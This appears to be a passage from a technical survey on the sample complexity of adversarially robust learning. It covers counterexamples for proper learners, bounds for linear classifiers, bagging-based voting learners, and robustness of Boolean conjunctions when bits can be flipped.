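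A large v means that uniform convergence may fail, but a proper learner could still succeed. In the table, for example, the learner could always return A, which is never wrong. Montasser and colleagues therefore remove classifiers like A from the class. Suppose there are six inputs, at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and one classifier for each of the 15 pairs of inputs. The classifier for a pair assigns label 0 to one point close to each of its two inputs and label 1 to everything else, and again no two classifiers share a point labeled 0. Every classifier now fails on exactly two of the six inputs. The data come from only four of the inputs, each with probability 1/4. The classifier for the two absent inputs has no robust error on this distribution, so the setting is realizable.

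Suppose the learner sees two examples, at 10 and 20. RERM discards every classifier that fails near either of them. Six classifiers remain, one for each pair from 30, 40, 50 and 60, and all six fit the training set equally well. If all choices of the four inputs were equally likely beforehand, the returned classifier has a robust error of 0 with probability 1/6, 0.25 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/6, for an average of 0.25. A different training objective would not help, because the learner has to return a member of the class, and every member fails on two inputs.

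The general construction has 3m inputs, one classifier for each set of m inputs, and distributions that are uniform on 2m of the inputs. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every proper learner with m examples, one of these distributions gives a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For a fixed m, more data solves the problem, because a learner that has seen all 2m inputs can identify which classifier to return. To extend the result to every sample size, they place the constructions for m = 1, 2, 3, ... at separate locations and merge all the classifiers into one class, which still has VC dimension 1. A classifier built for one location labels the inputs at every other location 0, so returning it does not help the learner at those locations. For any number of examples n, every proper learner therefore fails on some distribution at the location with m = n.

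On these distributions, a learner needs only one example to be accurate. It can identify the location from that example, and every classifier built for that location correctly labels all of the location's unaltered inputs. The gap between the number of examples needed for accuracy and for robustness is larger here than in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where a finite number of examples is enough for robustness.

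The proper learner fails because it must return a classifier from the class. An improper learner, which does not have this restriction, would need very little data. The majority vote of any three of the 15 classifiers is 1 everywhere, because at most one of them outputs 0 at any point. This majority vote is robust on all six inputs, but it does not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues show that improper learners can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension.

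The construction is artificial because few people would choose a class of classifiers that each fail at a handful of isolated points. It rules out any guarantee for RERM that depends only on the VC dimension, but it does not show that adversarial training must fail on a particular network. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether such a gap between proper and improper learners exists for the classes of neural networks used in practice.

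### Linear classifiers

Robustness does not raise the complexity of linear classifiers when the adversary can move an input by a bounded distance in any norm. Cullina and colleagues prove that v = p + 1 in this case, the same as the ordinary VC dimension.

The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier has only p + 1 adjustable numbers, its weights w and its offset b. With labels +1 and −1, its score on an example is y(⟨w, x⟩ − b). One can rescale w and b so that the most the adversary can lower the score is ρ. The classifier is then robustly correct when its score exceeds ρ.

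Because the scores depend linearly on p + 1 numbers, any set of more than p + 1 examples has fixed coefficients uᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of uᵢ·scoreᵢ is zero for every classifier. If the coefficients add up to a negative number, we flip all their signs. If a linear classifier were robustly correct on the examples with positive uᵢ and wrong on those with negative uᵢ, the sum of uᵢ(scoreᵢ − ρ) would be positive. But this sum equals −ρ times the sum of the coefficients, so it is at most zero. No linear classifier can therefore produce this pattern, and v cannot exceed p + 1.

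A stronger adversary can lower v. If the adversary can set 100 of 3,072 coordinates to any value, v drops from 3,073 to 2,973, because a robust classifier cannot depend on those coordinates.

RERM can therefore learn robust linear classifiers on every distribution with order p/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, the same rate as for ordinary accuracy. The √p rate for robustness in the Gaussian model is within this bound. The guarantee doesn't limit computing time. Cullina and colleagues note that RERM can't be implemented efficiently when errors are counted as 0 or 1, so practical methods minimize a smoother loss.

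### A limited number of alterations

RERM also works when the adversary can choose among at most k altered versions of each input. The n perturbation sets then contain at most nk points, which H can label in at most (enk/d)^d ways, so H can produce at most that many patterns of robust errors. If it produces all 2^v patterns on some v examples, then 2^v ≤ (evk/d)^d, so v is at most of order d·log k (for k of at least 2). The inequality limits v to about 12d for k = 100 and 26d for k = 1,000,000.

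Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, proved a weaker bound of order (d·k·log k + log(1/δ))/ε². It replaced an earlier bound that grew with 1/ε⁴ and the logarithm of the number of classifiers in H. A later version of the paper reduced k·log k to log k. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, gives this later bound for a single run of RERM in the realizable setting as d·log(k)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

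Montasser and colleagues point out that proper learners cannot always avoid the factor log k. In the example with six inputs, each input belongs to five pairs, so the construction needs five wrong points near each input. Defeating a learner given ten examples requires 30 inputs and about ten million wrong points near each. Learners that vote over several models can avoid the factor entirely, according to the 2026 bounds.

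A factor of log k is small for a list of a thousand possible stickers or rotations but large for pixel changes. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, then k is 3^3072 and log₂ k is about 4,870. Here log k is proportional to the number of coordinates, so the bound again grows with that number.

### Limits on the size of the weights

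Bounds based on v treat all linear classifiers alike, whatever the size of their weights. Rademacher complexity takes the weights into account by measuring how well a class can fit noise. Each training example is given a random sign, and the complexity is how well the scores of the best-fitting member of the class match those signs, averaged over all choices of signs. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) applies this measure to the robust loss. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust loss on new data exceeds the robust training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss plus 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

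As in the Gaussian model, an adversary who can change every coordinate by ρ lowers a linear classifier's score by ρ‖w‖₁ on every example. When the class tries to fit random signs, this adds a term equal to ρ‖w‖₁ times the average of n random signs, and such an average is of order 1/√n. The size of the extra term depends on how the class limits its weights:

- If ‖w‖₁ is at most W, the extra term is at most ρW/√n.
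- If the Euclidean length of w is at most W, the extra term is at most ρW√p/√n, because ‖w‖₁ can be √p times the length.

Yin and colleagues prove that these terms are unavoidable up to a constant factor, so the complexity must grow with p under a Euclidean limit. How much this matters depends on the data. With a Euclidean limit, the ordinary complexity is roughly W/√n times the typical length of an input. If an input has 3,072 coordinates that are all about 1 in size, its length is about √p. An adversary with ρ = 0.05 then raises the complexity by 5%, and offsetting that takes about 10% more examples. If each input instead has one coordinate of size 1 and zeros elsewhere, its length is 1. The same adversary then raises the upper bound to about 3.8 times its ordinary value, and offsetting that takes about 14 times as many examples.

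Limiting ‖w‖₁ removes the factor √p but helps only if a good classifier needs just a few coordinates. If a classifier spreads its weight evenly, its ‖w‖₁ is √p times its length, so the class must allow a W that is √p times larger, which brings the factor back. In experiments with 1,000 handwritten digits per run, Yin and colleagues found that penalizing ‖w‖₁ narrowed the gap between the robust training and test errors of linear classifiers. The gap widened as the number of coordinates grew.

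Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend the result to other adversaries. They measure sizes with ℓ_r norms, which add up the r-th powers of the absolute coordinates and take the r-th root. The case r = 1 is the sum of absolute values, r = 2 is Euclidean length, and r = ∞ is the largest coordinate. If an ℓ_r norm limits the adversary and an ℓ_s norm limits the weights, the extra term is of order

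ρW · max(p^(1 − 1/r − 1/s), 1) / √n.

The dependence on p disappears exactly when 1/r + 1/s ≥ 1. For example, an adversary who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of ρ adds no factor that depends on the dimension if the class limits the Euclidean length of its weights.

Neural networks are harder to analyse because even computing the robust loss of a given network can be difficult. Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the robust Rademacher complexity of neural networks that contains the term ρ√(p/n). A known upper bound for the ordinary loss depends on p only logarithmically, though it places additional limits on the weights. Uniform convergence can therefore be slow for robust networks, but this does not prove that every learner needs more examples.

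For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues also prove an upper bound that grows only logarithmically with p when the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer is limited. They derive it by replacing the robust training loss with a larger loss that is easier to compute. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that such bounds cannot limit the gap between robust training error and robust test error, because they control the complexity of a different loss. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this objection for networks with one hidden layer by bounding the complexity of the robust loss itself.

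### Tolerance for a slightly larger radius

One way to make robust learning easier is to weaken the learner's competition. In learning with tolerance, the adversary can move an input by up to ρ, but the learner only has to match the best robust error that H achieves at the larger radius (1 + α)ρ. Montasser reports that the best bound for this problem before 2026, by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, was of order

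( d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ) ) / ε,

up to logarithmic factors. The term p·log(1 + 1/α) has the same form as log k for a finite list of alterations. Covering a ball of radius ρ with balls of radius αρ takes roughly (1 + 1/α)^p of them, and the logarithm of that number is p·log(1 + 1/α).

For p = 3,072 and α = 0.1, this term is about 7,400. The 2019 bound of Montasser and colleagues, which does not require tolerance, has the dual VC dimension d\* as a factor instead. Since d\* can reach 2^(d+1) − 1, tolerance could improve the guarantee for some classes of VC dimension 12 or more. It does not improve the guarantee for linear classifiers, because their d\* is of the same order as d. The 2026 bounds for voting learners are smaller than both and do not require tolerance.

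Tolerance does not help proper learners in the counterexample. The six inputs are ten units apart, and raising the radius from 1 to 1.1 keeps their perturbation sets separate and adds no new misclassified points to them. The classifier for the two absent inputs is therefore still perfect at the larger radius, and the learner still has to guess which classifier that is.

### Allowing a small share of alterations to fail

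Robey and colleagues proposed a different relaxation, called probabilistic robustness. A classifier counts as correct on an input if it gives the right answer for all but a small share β of the alterations, measured by some distribution over the perturbation set. With a uniform distribution, every classifier in the six-input example is correct on every input, because a single wrong point has probability zero, so the proper learner can return any of them without seeing any examples.

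Giving the classifiers wider wrong regions makes the example harder again, but only up to a point. If the wrong regions of different classifiers do not overlap, then for any one input, fewer than 1/β classifiers can fail on more than a share β of its alterations. For every pattern of failures on v inputs to occur, at least 2^(v−1) classifiers must fail on each input, so v is less than 1 + log₂(1/β). With β = 1%, v is at most 7, and with β = 0 it has no limit. This calculation covers only classes with non-overlapping wrong regions.

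The guarantee that requires fewer examples is also weaker. A classifier that fails on 1% of alterations may be good enough when the alterations are random, as with sensor noise, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker who searches for the failures.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns the number of parameters a model needs, not the number of examples. A model can fit n noisy examples with roughly n parameters. Under certain assumptions about the data and the model, it needs roughly np parameters to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Here p is the number of input dimensions, and for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, np is about 154 million. The law applies to a given training set. It does not determine how many examples are needed for low robust error on new inputs, because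 a model can fit its training examples smoothly and still be wrong elsewhere. The law implies that a model of fixed size cannot keep fitting noisy examples smoothly as their number grows, but this limit does not apply to a model that leaves the noise unfitted. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite 2026 work by More and colleagues that connects such laws to robust error on new data. Hanneke and Shaeiri also suggest that voting over several models may supply extra capacity much as additional parameters do, but they have not proved an equivalence.

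## Voting over robustly trained models: no extra cost in the worst case

Improper learners avoid the failure of proper ones, but they may still need many examples under the bound Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019. In the realizable setting, that bound is of order d·d\*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and d\* can be exponential in d. For d = 10, d·d\* can be as large as 20,470, while the corresponding factor for ordinary accuracy is 10.

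The factor d\* came from their learner's use of boosting, which trains models one after another, with each new model focused on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then takes their vote. Order d\* models are enough to reproduce the vote, and each depends on order d training examples, so order d·d\* examples determine the final classifier. The remaining examples serve as a test set, which guarantees a low error once n is well above d·d\*. Nobody had shown that robust learning needed so many examples.

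Two papers from 2026 show that adversarial robustness does not require more training examples than ordinary accuracy, up to constant factors. In August, Montasser proved that order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough in the realizable setting. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound with a different algorithm, along with a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for the agnostic setting. Both bounds match the rates for ordinary accuracy and hold for every choice of perturbation sets.

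The rates can't be improved in general, because ordinary learning is the special case where U(x) contains only x. According to *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026), the classical lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε holds when the class has at least three members and ε and δ are below certain constants. In the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets, robustness therefore requires at most a constant factor more training examples than accuracy does.

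### Training on random parts of the data

Both algorithms are forms of bagging, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same kind of model on many random parts of the training set and lets the models vote. Here RERM trains each voter, so each makes the fewest possible robust errors on its own part of the data.

The two algorithms choose these parts differently. Montasser uses bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2, which they call binomial bagging. The exact form of binomial bagging trains one voter on each subset of the training set.

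The class with six inputs from the previous section shows how a vote can be robust when none of the classifiers voting is robust. In this class, the classifier for each pair of inputs is wrong at one point near each input in the pair, and no two classifiers share a wrong point. Suppose the data come from inputs 10, 20, 30 and 40 with equal probability, and the training set contains 10, 20 and 30 once each. Several classifiers usually fit equally well, so suppose RERM picks the one for the two lowest inputs missing from its part of the data.

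| Examples kept | Classifier returned is wrong near | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 and 20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 and 30 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 and 30 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 10 and 20 | 0.5 |
| 10, 20 | 30 and 40 | 0.5 |
| 10, 30 | 20 and 40 | 0.5 |
| 20, 30 | 10 and 40 | 0.5 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 40 and 50 | 0.25 |

Every voter has a robust error of at least 0.25, including the one trained on all three examples, but the majority vote has a robust error of zero. Four of the eight voters are wrong somewhere near input 40, but at four different points, so the other seven outvote the wrong one at each point. The most voters wrong at any one point is two, because the classifier for 10 and 20 appears twice.

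This result depends on how RERM breaks ties. The classifier for 40 and 50 fits every part of this training set. If RERM always returned it, all eight votes would be the same and the robust error would be 0.25. Voting therefore doesn't remove the need for data. Once the training set includes input 40, the voters trained on that input can no longer return this classifier.

### Why a vote is easier to protect than a single model

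An adversary facing a single classifier can search the whole perturbation set for a point where that classifier is wrong. This point may change completely with the training set. This is why bounds for a single run of RERM grow with the number of alterations, and why there may be no finite bound when that number is infinite. Against a vote, the adversary has to find one point where at least half the voters are wrong.

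Montasser's proof uses this difference. For each input x, let z(x) be the alteration that RERM is most likely to misclassify when trained on a random set of n examples. z(x) depends on the distribution and the RERM rule, but not on any particular training set. The proof replaces every input x with z(x). In the realizable setting, RERM makes no robust errors on its training examples, so it also labels all the replaced training examples correctly. It therefore behaves like an ordinary learner with zero training error on a problem of VC dimension at most d.

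If a(x) is the probability that RERM misclassifies z(x), then the average of a(x)² over inputs is the probability that two independently trained classifiers both misclassify z(x). A known result for such learners bounds this average by a constant times d/n. The probability that a(x) is at least 1/2 is then at most four times this bound. For all other inputs, RERM classifies z(x) correctly more than half the time, and it does at least as well on every other alteration because z(x) is the worst case. A majority vote over classifiers trained on many independent training sets would therefore be robust on all but a fraction of order d/n of the inputs.

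A real learner has only one training set, so it uses bootstrap samples in place of independent training sets. A bootstrap sample leaves out any given example with probability at least about 1/e, or 37%. Montasser tests the vote on each example using the voters trained without it.

The same idea works for problems without adversaries. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) studies a model that writes out a chain of T reasoning steps and fails if any step is wrong. The T steps play the role of T possible alterations of an input. For a single model that reproduces every training chain, the known bound on the number of examples includes a factor of log T, which is unavoidable in some cases. Altabaa and colleagues prove that bagging removes this factor when each step has two possible values. Different models may be wrong at different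 steps, but on most new problems the majority vote is right at every step.

### Counting the mistakes of binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri give a more elementary proof, based on a leave-one-out test. They take a training set of n examples on which some member of H makes no robust errors. They then remove one example, let the RERMs trained on subsets of the other n − 1 examples vote, and check whether the vote is right on every alteration of the removed example. They repeat this for each example and prove that the vote fails on at most 60d of them, however large n is.

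If the vote fails on example i, there is an altered input zᵢ in U(xᵢ), called the witness for the mistake, that at least half of the voters trained without example i misclassify. Any RERM trained on a subset that includes example i classifies zᵢ correctly, because it makes no robust errors on its training examples.

**Many subsets produce many errors.** A random subset of the whole training set omits example i with probability 1/2, and when it does, its RERM is wrong at zᵢ with probability at least 1/2. On average, the RERM is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q witnesses. For at least 1/16 of the subsets, the RERM must be wrong at q/5 or more witnesses, because otherwise the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

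**Few subsets can produce the same errors.** Now fix a set of at least q/5 witnesses and ask which subsets could give a RERM that is wrong at exactly those witnesses. Such a subset must omit all of the corresponding examples, because keeping any of them would make the RERM right at its witness. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets meets this condition. By Sauer's lemma, the members of H can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q points. The share of subsets whose RERM is wrong at q/5 or more witnesses is therefore at most

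(eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5).

This share must also be at least 1/16, which is impossible for large q because the exponential shrinks much faster than the other factor grows. At q = 60d, the expression equals about (163/4096)^d, which is at most 0.04 and so below 1/16. It keeps falling as q grows, so the number of mistakes must be less than 60d. The cutoffs of q/5 and 1/16 are one choice that gives this bound.

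This argument uses only one point from a perturbation set for each mistake, so the number of alterations in each set doesn't matter, whereas it does in uniform convergence.

The leave-one-out count also gives the expected error on new data. All the examples come from the same distribution, so the removed example is as good a test as a new one. A vote trained on n − 1 examples therefore has an expected robust error of at most 60d/n. For d = 10 and n = 60,000, the bound is 1%.

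### From an average to a guarantee

A bound on the expected error still allows some training sets to give much worse results. An expected error of at most 60d/n directly implies only that the error exceeds 60d/(δn) with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, this bound is 20 times 60d/n, whereas the optimal rate only adds a term of order log(1/δ)/n.

To reach the optimal rate, both papers adapt a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2023 for ordinary learning. The learner builds many votes, each from the first t training examples for a different value of t. If t runs from n/2 to n − 1, then example t + 1 is a fresh test for the vote built from the first t examples.

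Given the first t + 1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last, so the leave-one-out bound implies that the vote fails on the last one with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). These bounds add up to about 42d over the second half of the training set. Standard concentration inequalities then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of failed tests is at most of order d + log(1/δ) and the average robust error of the n/2 votes is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

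Hanneke and Shaeiri's final classifier takes the majority of these votes. It can be wrong at a point only if at least half of the votes are wrong there, so its robust error is at most twice their average robust error.

### When no member of the class is fully robust

This factor of two only changes the constant in the realizable setting, but it matters in the agnostic setting. If the best robust error in H is 5%, doubling it gives 10%, and more data would not lower the guarantee below that.

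Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of voters that choose label 1 as a score between 0 and 1, and learn the cutoff from data. The learner divides the training set into three equal parts. It averages scores built from initial segments containing between one third and two thirds of the training set. It then chooses the cutoff with the fewest robust errors on the last third.

Finding this cutoff takes little data. For an example with label 1, only the lowest score among its alterations matters. If the scores range from 0.55 to 0.9, for instance, the classifier is robustly correct on that example for every cutoff up to 0.55. For an example with label 0, only the highest score matters. This reduces each example to a single number, so the learner only has to choose a threshold on a line, and the class of such thresholds has VC dimension 1. For this step, Hanneke and Shaeiri use a result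 that Mathiasen and colleagues proved for ordinary accuracy.

The leave-one-out argument must also change, because RERM may now make robust errors on the examples it was trained on. The loss on a removed example becomes the largest difference between the score and the label over all its alterations. The proof counts only the part of this loss above α. Summed over the examples, this part is at most r + Cd/α, where r is the smallest number of robust errors that any member of H makes on the training set, and C is a constant. If the proof counted the full loss, the extra term would grow like √(dn).

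A small α keeps the multiple of the best robust error close to one but makes the term Cd/α large. If R\* is the best robust error in H, the best compromise gives an excess over R\* of order

√( R\*(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n.

Mathiasen and colleagues' optimal bound for ordinary accuracy has the same form, with the best classification error in place of R\*. The learner doesn't need α or R\* as input, since α appears only in the proof.

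Montasser also covers the agnostic setting by converting his realizable learner with a general method from 2019. The conversion multiplies d by log² n in his bound, which makes it slightly weaker than the optimal rate.

### The price in computation

Exact binomial bagging is impractical because even 100 examples have about 10^30 subsets. Both papers therefore replace the full vote with a vote among randomly chosen voters. With on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) random voters, where d\* is the dual VC dimension, the share that chooses each label is close to the share in the full vote at every input simultaneously. Montasser's whole algorithm needs only this many calls to RERM. The sampled version of binomial bagging needs on the order of d\* + log(n/δ) calls for each initial segment of the data.

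Montasser also proves that the dependence on d\* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only by calling RERM. For every d, he constructs classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 where any learner that makes fewer than d\* calls can have robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has.

For d = 1, his construction has d\* = 3, so two calls are not enough. Suppose the calls return classifiers A and B. The construction ensures that two points have the following labels.

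| Classifier | Label at point u | Label at point v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| Every other classifier in the class | 1 | 0 |

The fully robust classifier is almost certainly among the others, because the class is so large that many candidates remain after any number of examples. The adversary can move an input with label 1 to u and an input with label 0 to v. A and B each give u and v the same label, so the learner cannot tell which is which. The construction repeats this arrangement in many separate regions and shuffles the points in each, so what the learner finds out in one region doesn't help in another. In a new region it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Adding any other classifier would remove the need to guess, because the majority vote of the three is right at both points.

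The number of training runs can therefore be exponential in d, even though the number of examples is not. For d = 10, d\* can be 2,047, and for d = 20 it can be about 2.1 million. For linear classifiers, d\* is only of order p, but that still means thousands of models for CIFAR-10 images. The models are independent, so a learner with enough hardware can train them in parallel, whereas the 2019 boosting method had to train its models in sequence.

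Fewer voters may be enough when the number of possible alterations is limited. For reasoning chains of T steps, Altabaa and colleagues need only about log₂(2T/δ) voters, or 16 for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, because the sampled vote has to match the full vote only at the T steps of each chain. The same reasoning should apply to an adversary with k possible alterations, with k in place of T. This does not contradict Montasser's lower bound, which uses perturbation sets with an enormous number of points.

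Some users will want a single model rather than thousands. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that this is possible if H has a small projection number, written k_p. This is the smallest number k, starting from 2, for which the following holds. Given any collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share 1/k of them disagree with it. A proper learner can then reach robust error ε with a number of examples of order

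(d·k_p·log k_p + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Thresholds on a line have k_p = 2, because the majority of several thresholds is also a threshold. In the six-input class, k_p is 15. The majority of all 15 classifiers outputs 1 everywhere, and at most one of them disagrees at any point, but no member of the class outputs 1 everywhere. In the general construction that makes proper learners fail, k_p grows without limit.

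### Why the Gaussian gap remains

Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness takes up to √p times as many examples as accuracy for two Gaussian classes, and their lower bound covers every learner, including one that uses bagging. This is consistent with the 2026 theorems, which compare the number of examples that accuracy needs on its hardest distribution with the number that robustness needs on its hardest distribution. The Gaussian result compares the two on one family of distributions where accuracy needs unusually few examples.

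The table shows the difference in scale for p = 10,000, where linear classifiers have d = 10,001. It gives the numbers of examples for an error of 1% and a fixed ρ, with all constants set to one and the log(1/δ) term left out.

| Data | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes | 1 | 11 to 100 |
| Worst-case distribution, d/ε | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The range for robustness is √p/ln p to √p. Even the more explicit condition of Schmidt and colleagues, n ≥ 64ρ²√p, requires only 400 examples for ρ = 1/4. The Gaussian figures are thousands of times smaller than the worst-case bound, so needing 100 or 400 examples instead of one is still well within that bound.

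The hardest distributions for accuracy have many rare inputs, so they look very different from two Gaussian clouds. The 2026 theorems do not limit the ratio between the number of training examples needed for robustness and the number needed for accuracy on any particular distribution.

For someone with a particular dataset, the Gaussian result may be more relevant than the worst-case theorems. If the classes are easy to separate, accuracy will need far fewer than d/ε examples, and robustness may need many times more than accuracy does. The worst-case theorems rule out a different possibility, left open by the 2019 bound, that some hypothesis classes need exponentially more examples for robustness than for accuracy.

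### Limits of the guarantee

The theorems bound the learner's robust error relative to the best robust error in H, which may be high. If every member of H has a robust error of at least 40%, the theorems can't guarantee an error below 40%. They also don't specify how large H must be to contain a robust classifier. A class rich enough to contain one may have a much larger VC dimension d than a class that contains only an accurate classifier, and this would increase d/ε.

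The constants are too large for planning dataset sizes. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,073, so the leave-one-out bound of 60d/n falls to 1% only at about 18 million examples, and the dataset has 50,000 training images. Turning the bound on expected error into a high-probability guarantee raises the constant further.

Both algorithms also assume that RERM finds a classifier with the fewest possible robust errors. Adversarial training only approximates this in practice, but the realizable proofs require every voter to correctly classify all alterations of its own training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would still improve robustness on new data, but leave the question to future experiments.

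The number of examples a given class needs against a given adversary also remains unknown, though it can be far below the general rate. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro conjectured a formula for it in 2022, but Hanneke and Shaeiri still list the conjecture as open.

Both 2026 papers are preprints, so it is worth checking for revisions or a published version before relying on them. Both disclose that AI models helped develop ideas for the proofs. The realizable rate is better supported because it has two independent proofs, while the optimal agnostic rate comes only from Hanneke and Shaeiri.

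## Boolean inputs whose true label can change under alteration

The 2026 guarantees for voting learners count a prediction for an altered input as wrong when it differs from the original input's label. This makes sense if alterations are too small to change the true label. But when an input is a list of yes-or-no facts, changing one fact can change the true label. A second definition of robust error therefore compares the prediction with the altered input's true label. Under this definition, robustness can require exponentially more training examples than accuracy, and sometimes no number of examples is enough.

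### Two definitions of robust error

Let c be the true concept, the rule that gives every possible input its correct label. The robust error used so far compares h(z) with c(X), so call it the original-label error. The second definition replaces c(X) with c(z):

true-label error = P[ h(z) ≠ c(z) for at least one z in U(X) ].

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) formalized the second definition and called it "error-region" risk, because the adversary tries to push an input into the region where h and c disagree. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the two definitions "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball".

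Suppose a bank should approve a loan application (label 1) only if it meets three conditions. The input has three bits, one per condition, and the true concept is the conjunction "x₁ and x₂ and x₃". All eight inputs are equally likely, and the adversary may flip one bit.

| Classifier | Classification error | Original-label error | True-label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ and x₃ (the true concept) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
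| always 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Under the original-label definition, the classifier that rejects everyone ranks above the true concept. The true concept fails on 111, because flipping any bit changes its output to 0, and on 110, 101 and 011, because one flip turns each of them into 111. These outputs are correct for the altered applications but differ from the labels of the original ones. Under the true-label definition, the ranking reverses. Rejecting everyone now fails on the same four inputs, because the adversary can reach 111 from each of them.

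A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits on some list are 1, so flipping any listed bit changes the true label. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that a classifier that exactly matches a parity function therefore has an original-label error of 1, the maximum possible.

The two definitions agree when no permitted alteration changes the true label. Otherwise, a low error under one definition does not guarantee a low error under the other. If every application in the example were 110, the classifier that always answers 0 would have an original-label error of 0 and a true-label error of 1.

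Under the true-label definition, the true concept c always has zero error, so any class that contains c contains a perfect classifier. Finding it is difficult because a training example gives the correct label only for the unaltered input.

### One flipped bit, any distribution

Gourdeau and colleagues show the problem with two possible true concepts, one that labels an input by its first bit and one that labels it by its second. The two bits are equal in every input drawn from the distribution, so both concepts are perfectly accurate on it, and a learner can pick either one without seeing any data. The adversary then flips the first bit of a new input. The two concepts give the altered input different labels, so any answer is wrong under one of them. If each concept is equally likely to be the true one, every learner has an expected true-label error of at least 1/2 on these altered inputs,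 however many examples it has seen.

They extend this argument to every class except trivial ones, which contain either a single classifier or two that disagree on every input. Any other class contains two classifiers that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. Changing an input where they agree into one where they disagree, one bit at a time, leads to an input z where they agree but flipping one more bit makes them disagree. The proof uses a distribution heavily concentrated around z, so a training set is unlikely to distinguish the two classifiers.

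In this general version, every input has a positive probability, so enough examples would eventually suffice for learning, but the number can be enormous. Suppose the first two bits are independent, and each is 0 with probability one in a billion and 1 otherwise. A million examples then have only about a 0.2% chance of containing an input where the two bits differ, while the adversary can create such an input from almost every new one by flipping a single bit. For any number of examples that grows polynomially with p, 1/ε and 1/δ, some distribution makes the inputs needed for learning too rare. Therefore, no non-trivial class is distribution-free learnable with polynomially many examples, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

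### Conjunctions under the uniform distribution

The distributions in these proofs are artificial, so Gourdeau and colleagues also studied the uniform distribution, where all 2^p inputs are equally likely. They considered monotone conjunctions, which output 1 exactly when every bit on a fixed list is 1, as in the loan example. Polynomially many examples are enough to learn these if the adversary can flip up to order log p bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log p.

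To see why more flips cause trouble, let ρ = 10 and take two conjunctions of 20 bits each that share no bits. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying each one. With up to about 363,000 examples, there is at least an even chance that no example satisfies either conjunction, in which case every training label is 0, whichever conjunction is the true one.

About 59% of new inputs have at least 10 of the second conjunction's 20 bits set to 1, so the adversary can set the rest to 1 with at most 10 flips. The second conjunction then labels the altered input 1, while the first almost always still labels it 0. Whichever label a classifier gives is wrong under one of the two conjunctions when they disagree, so its true-label error is at least about 29% for one of them. Ordinary accuracy requires no data here, because a classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one unaltered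 input in a million.

The number of examples in this argument grows like 4^ρ, from about 355 for ρ = 5 flips to 372 million for 15. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) turns the argument into an explicit bound. For every κ below 2 and sufficiently large p, robustly learning monotone conjunctions requires at least 2^(κρ) examples, compared with order p for ordinary accuracy. When ρ = log₂ p, 4^ρ equals p², which is still polynomial, but when ρ grows faster than log p, the bound exceeds every polynomial in p.

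The upper bound uses the standard algorithm for learning conjunctions. The algorithm starts with a list of all p bits and removes every bit that is 0 in an example with label 1. It never removes a bit that belongs to the true conjunction. The proof considers two cases, depending on the length l of the true conjunction.

If l is at most of order log p, examples with label 1 are common enough for the algorithm to remove all the unnecessary bits. This takes about 2^(l+1) · ln(p/δ) examples, which is polynomial in p. The algorithm then returns the true concept, so flipping any number of bits cannot produce an error.

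If l is larger, a random input typically has about l/2 of the conjunction's bits set to 0, more than an adversary can change with log p flips. The learned list contains the whole true list, so the classifier can be wrong only on inputs whose true label is 1, and the adversary can rarely reach such an input.

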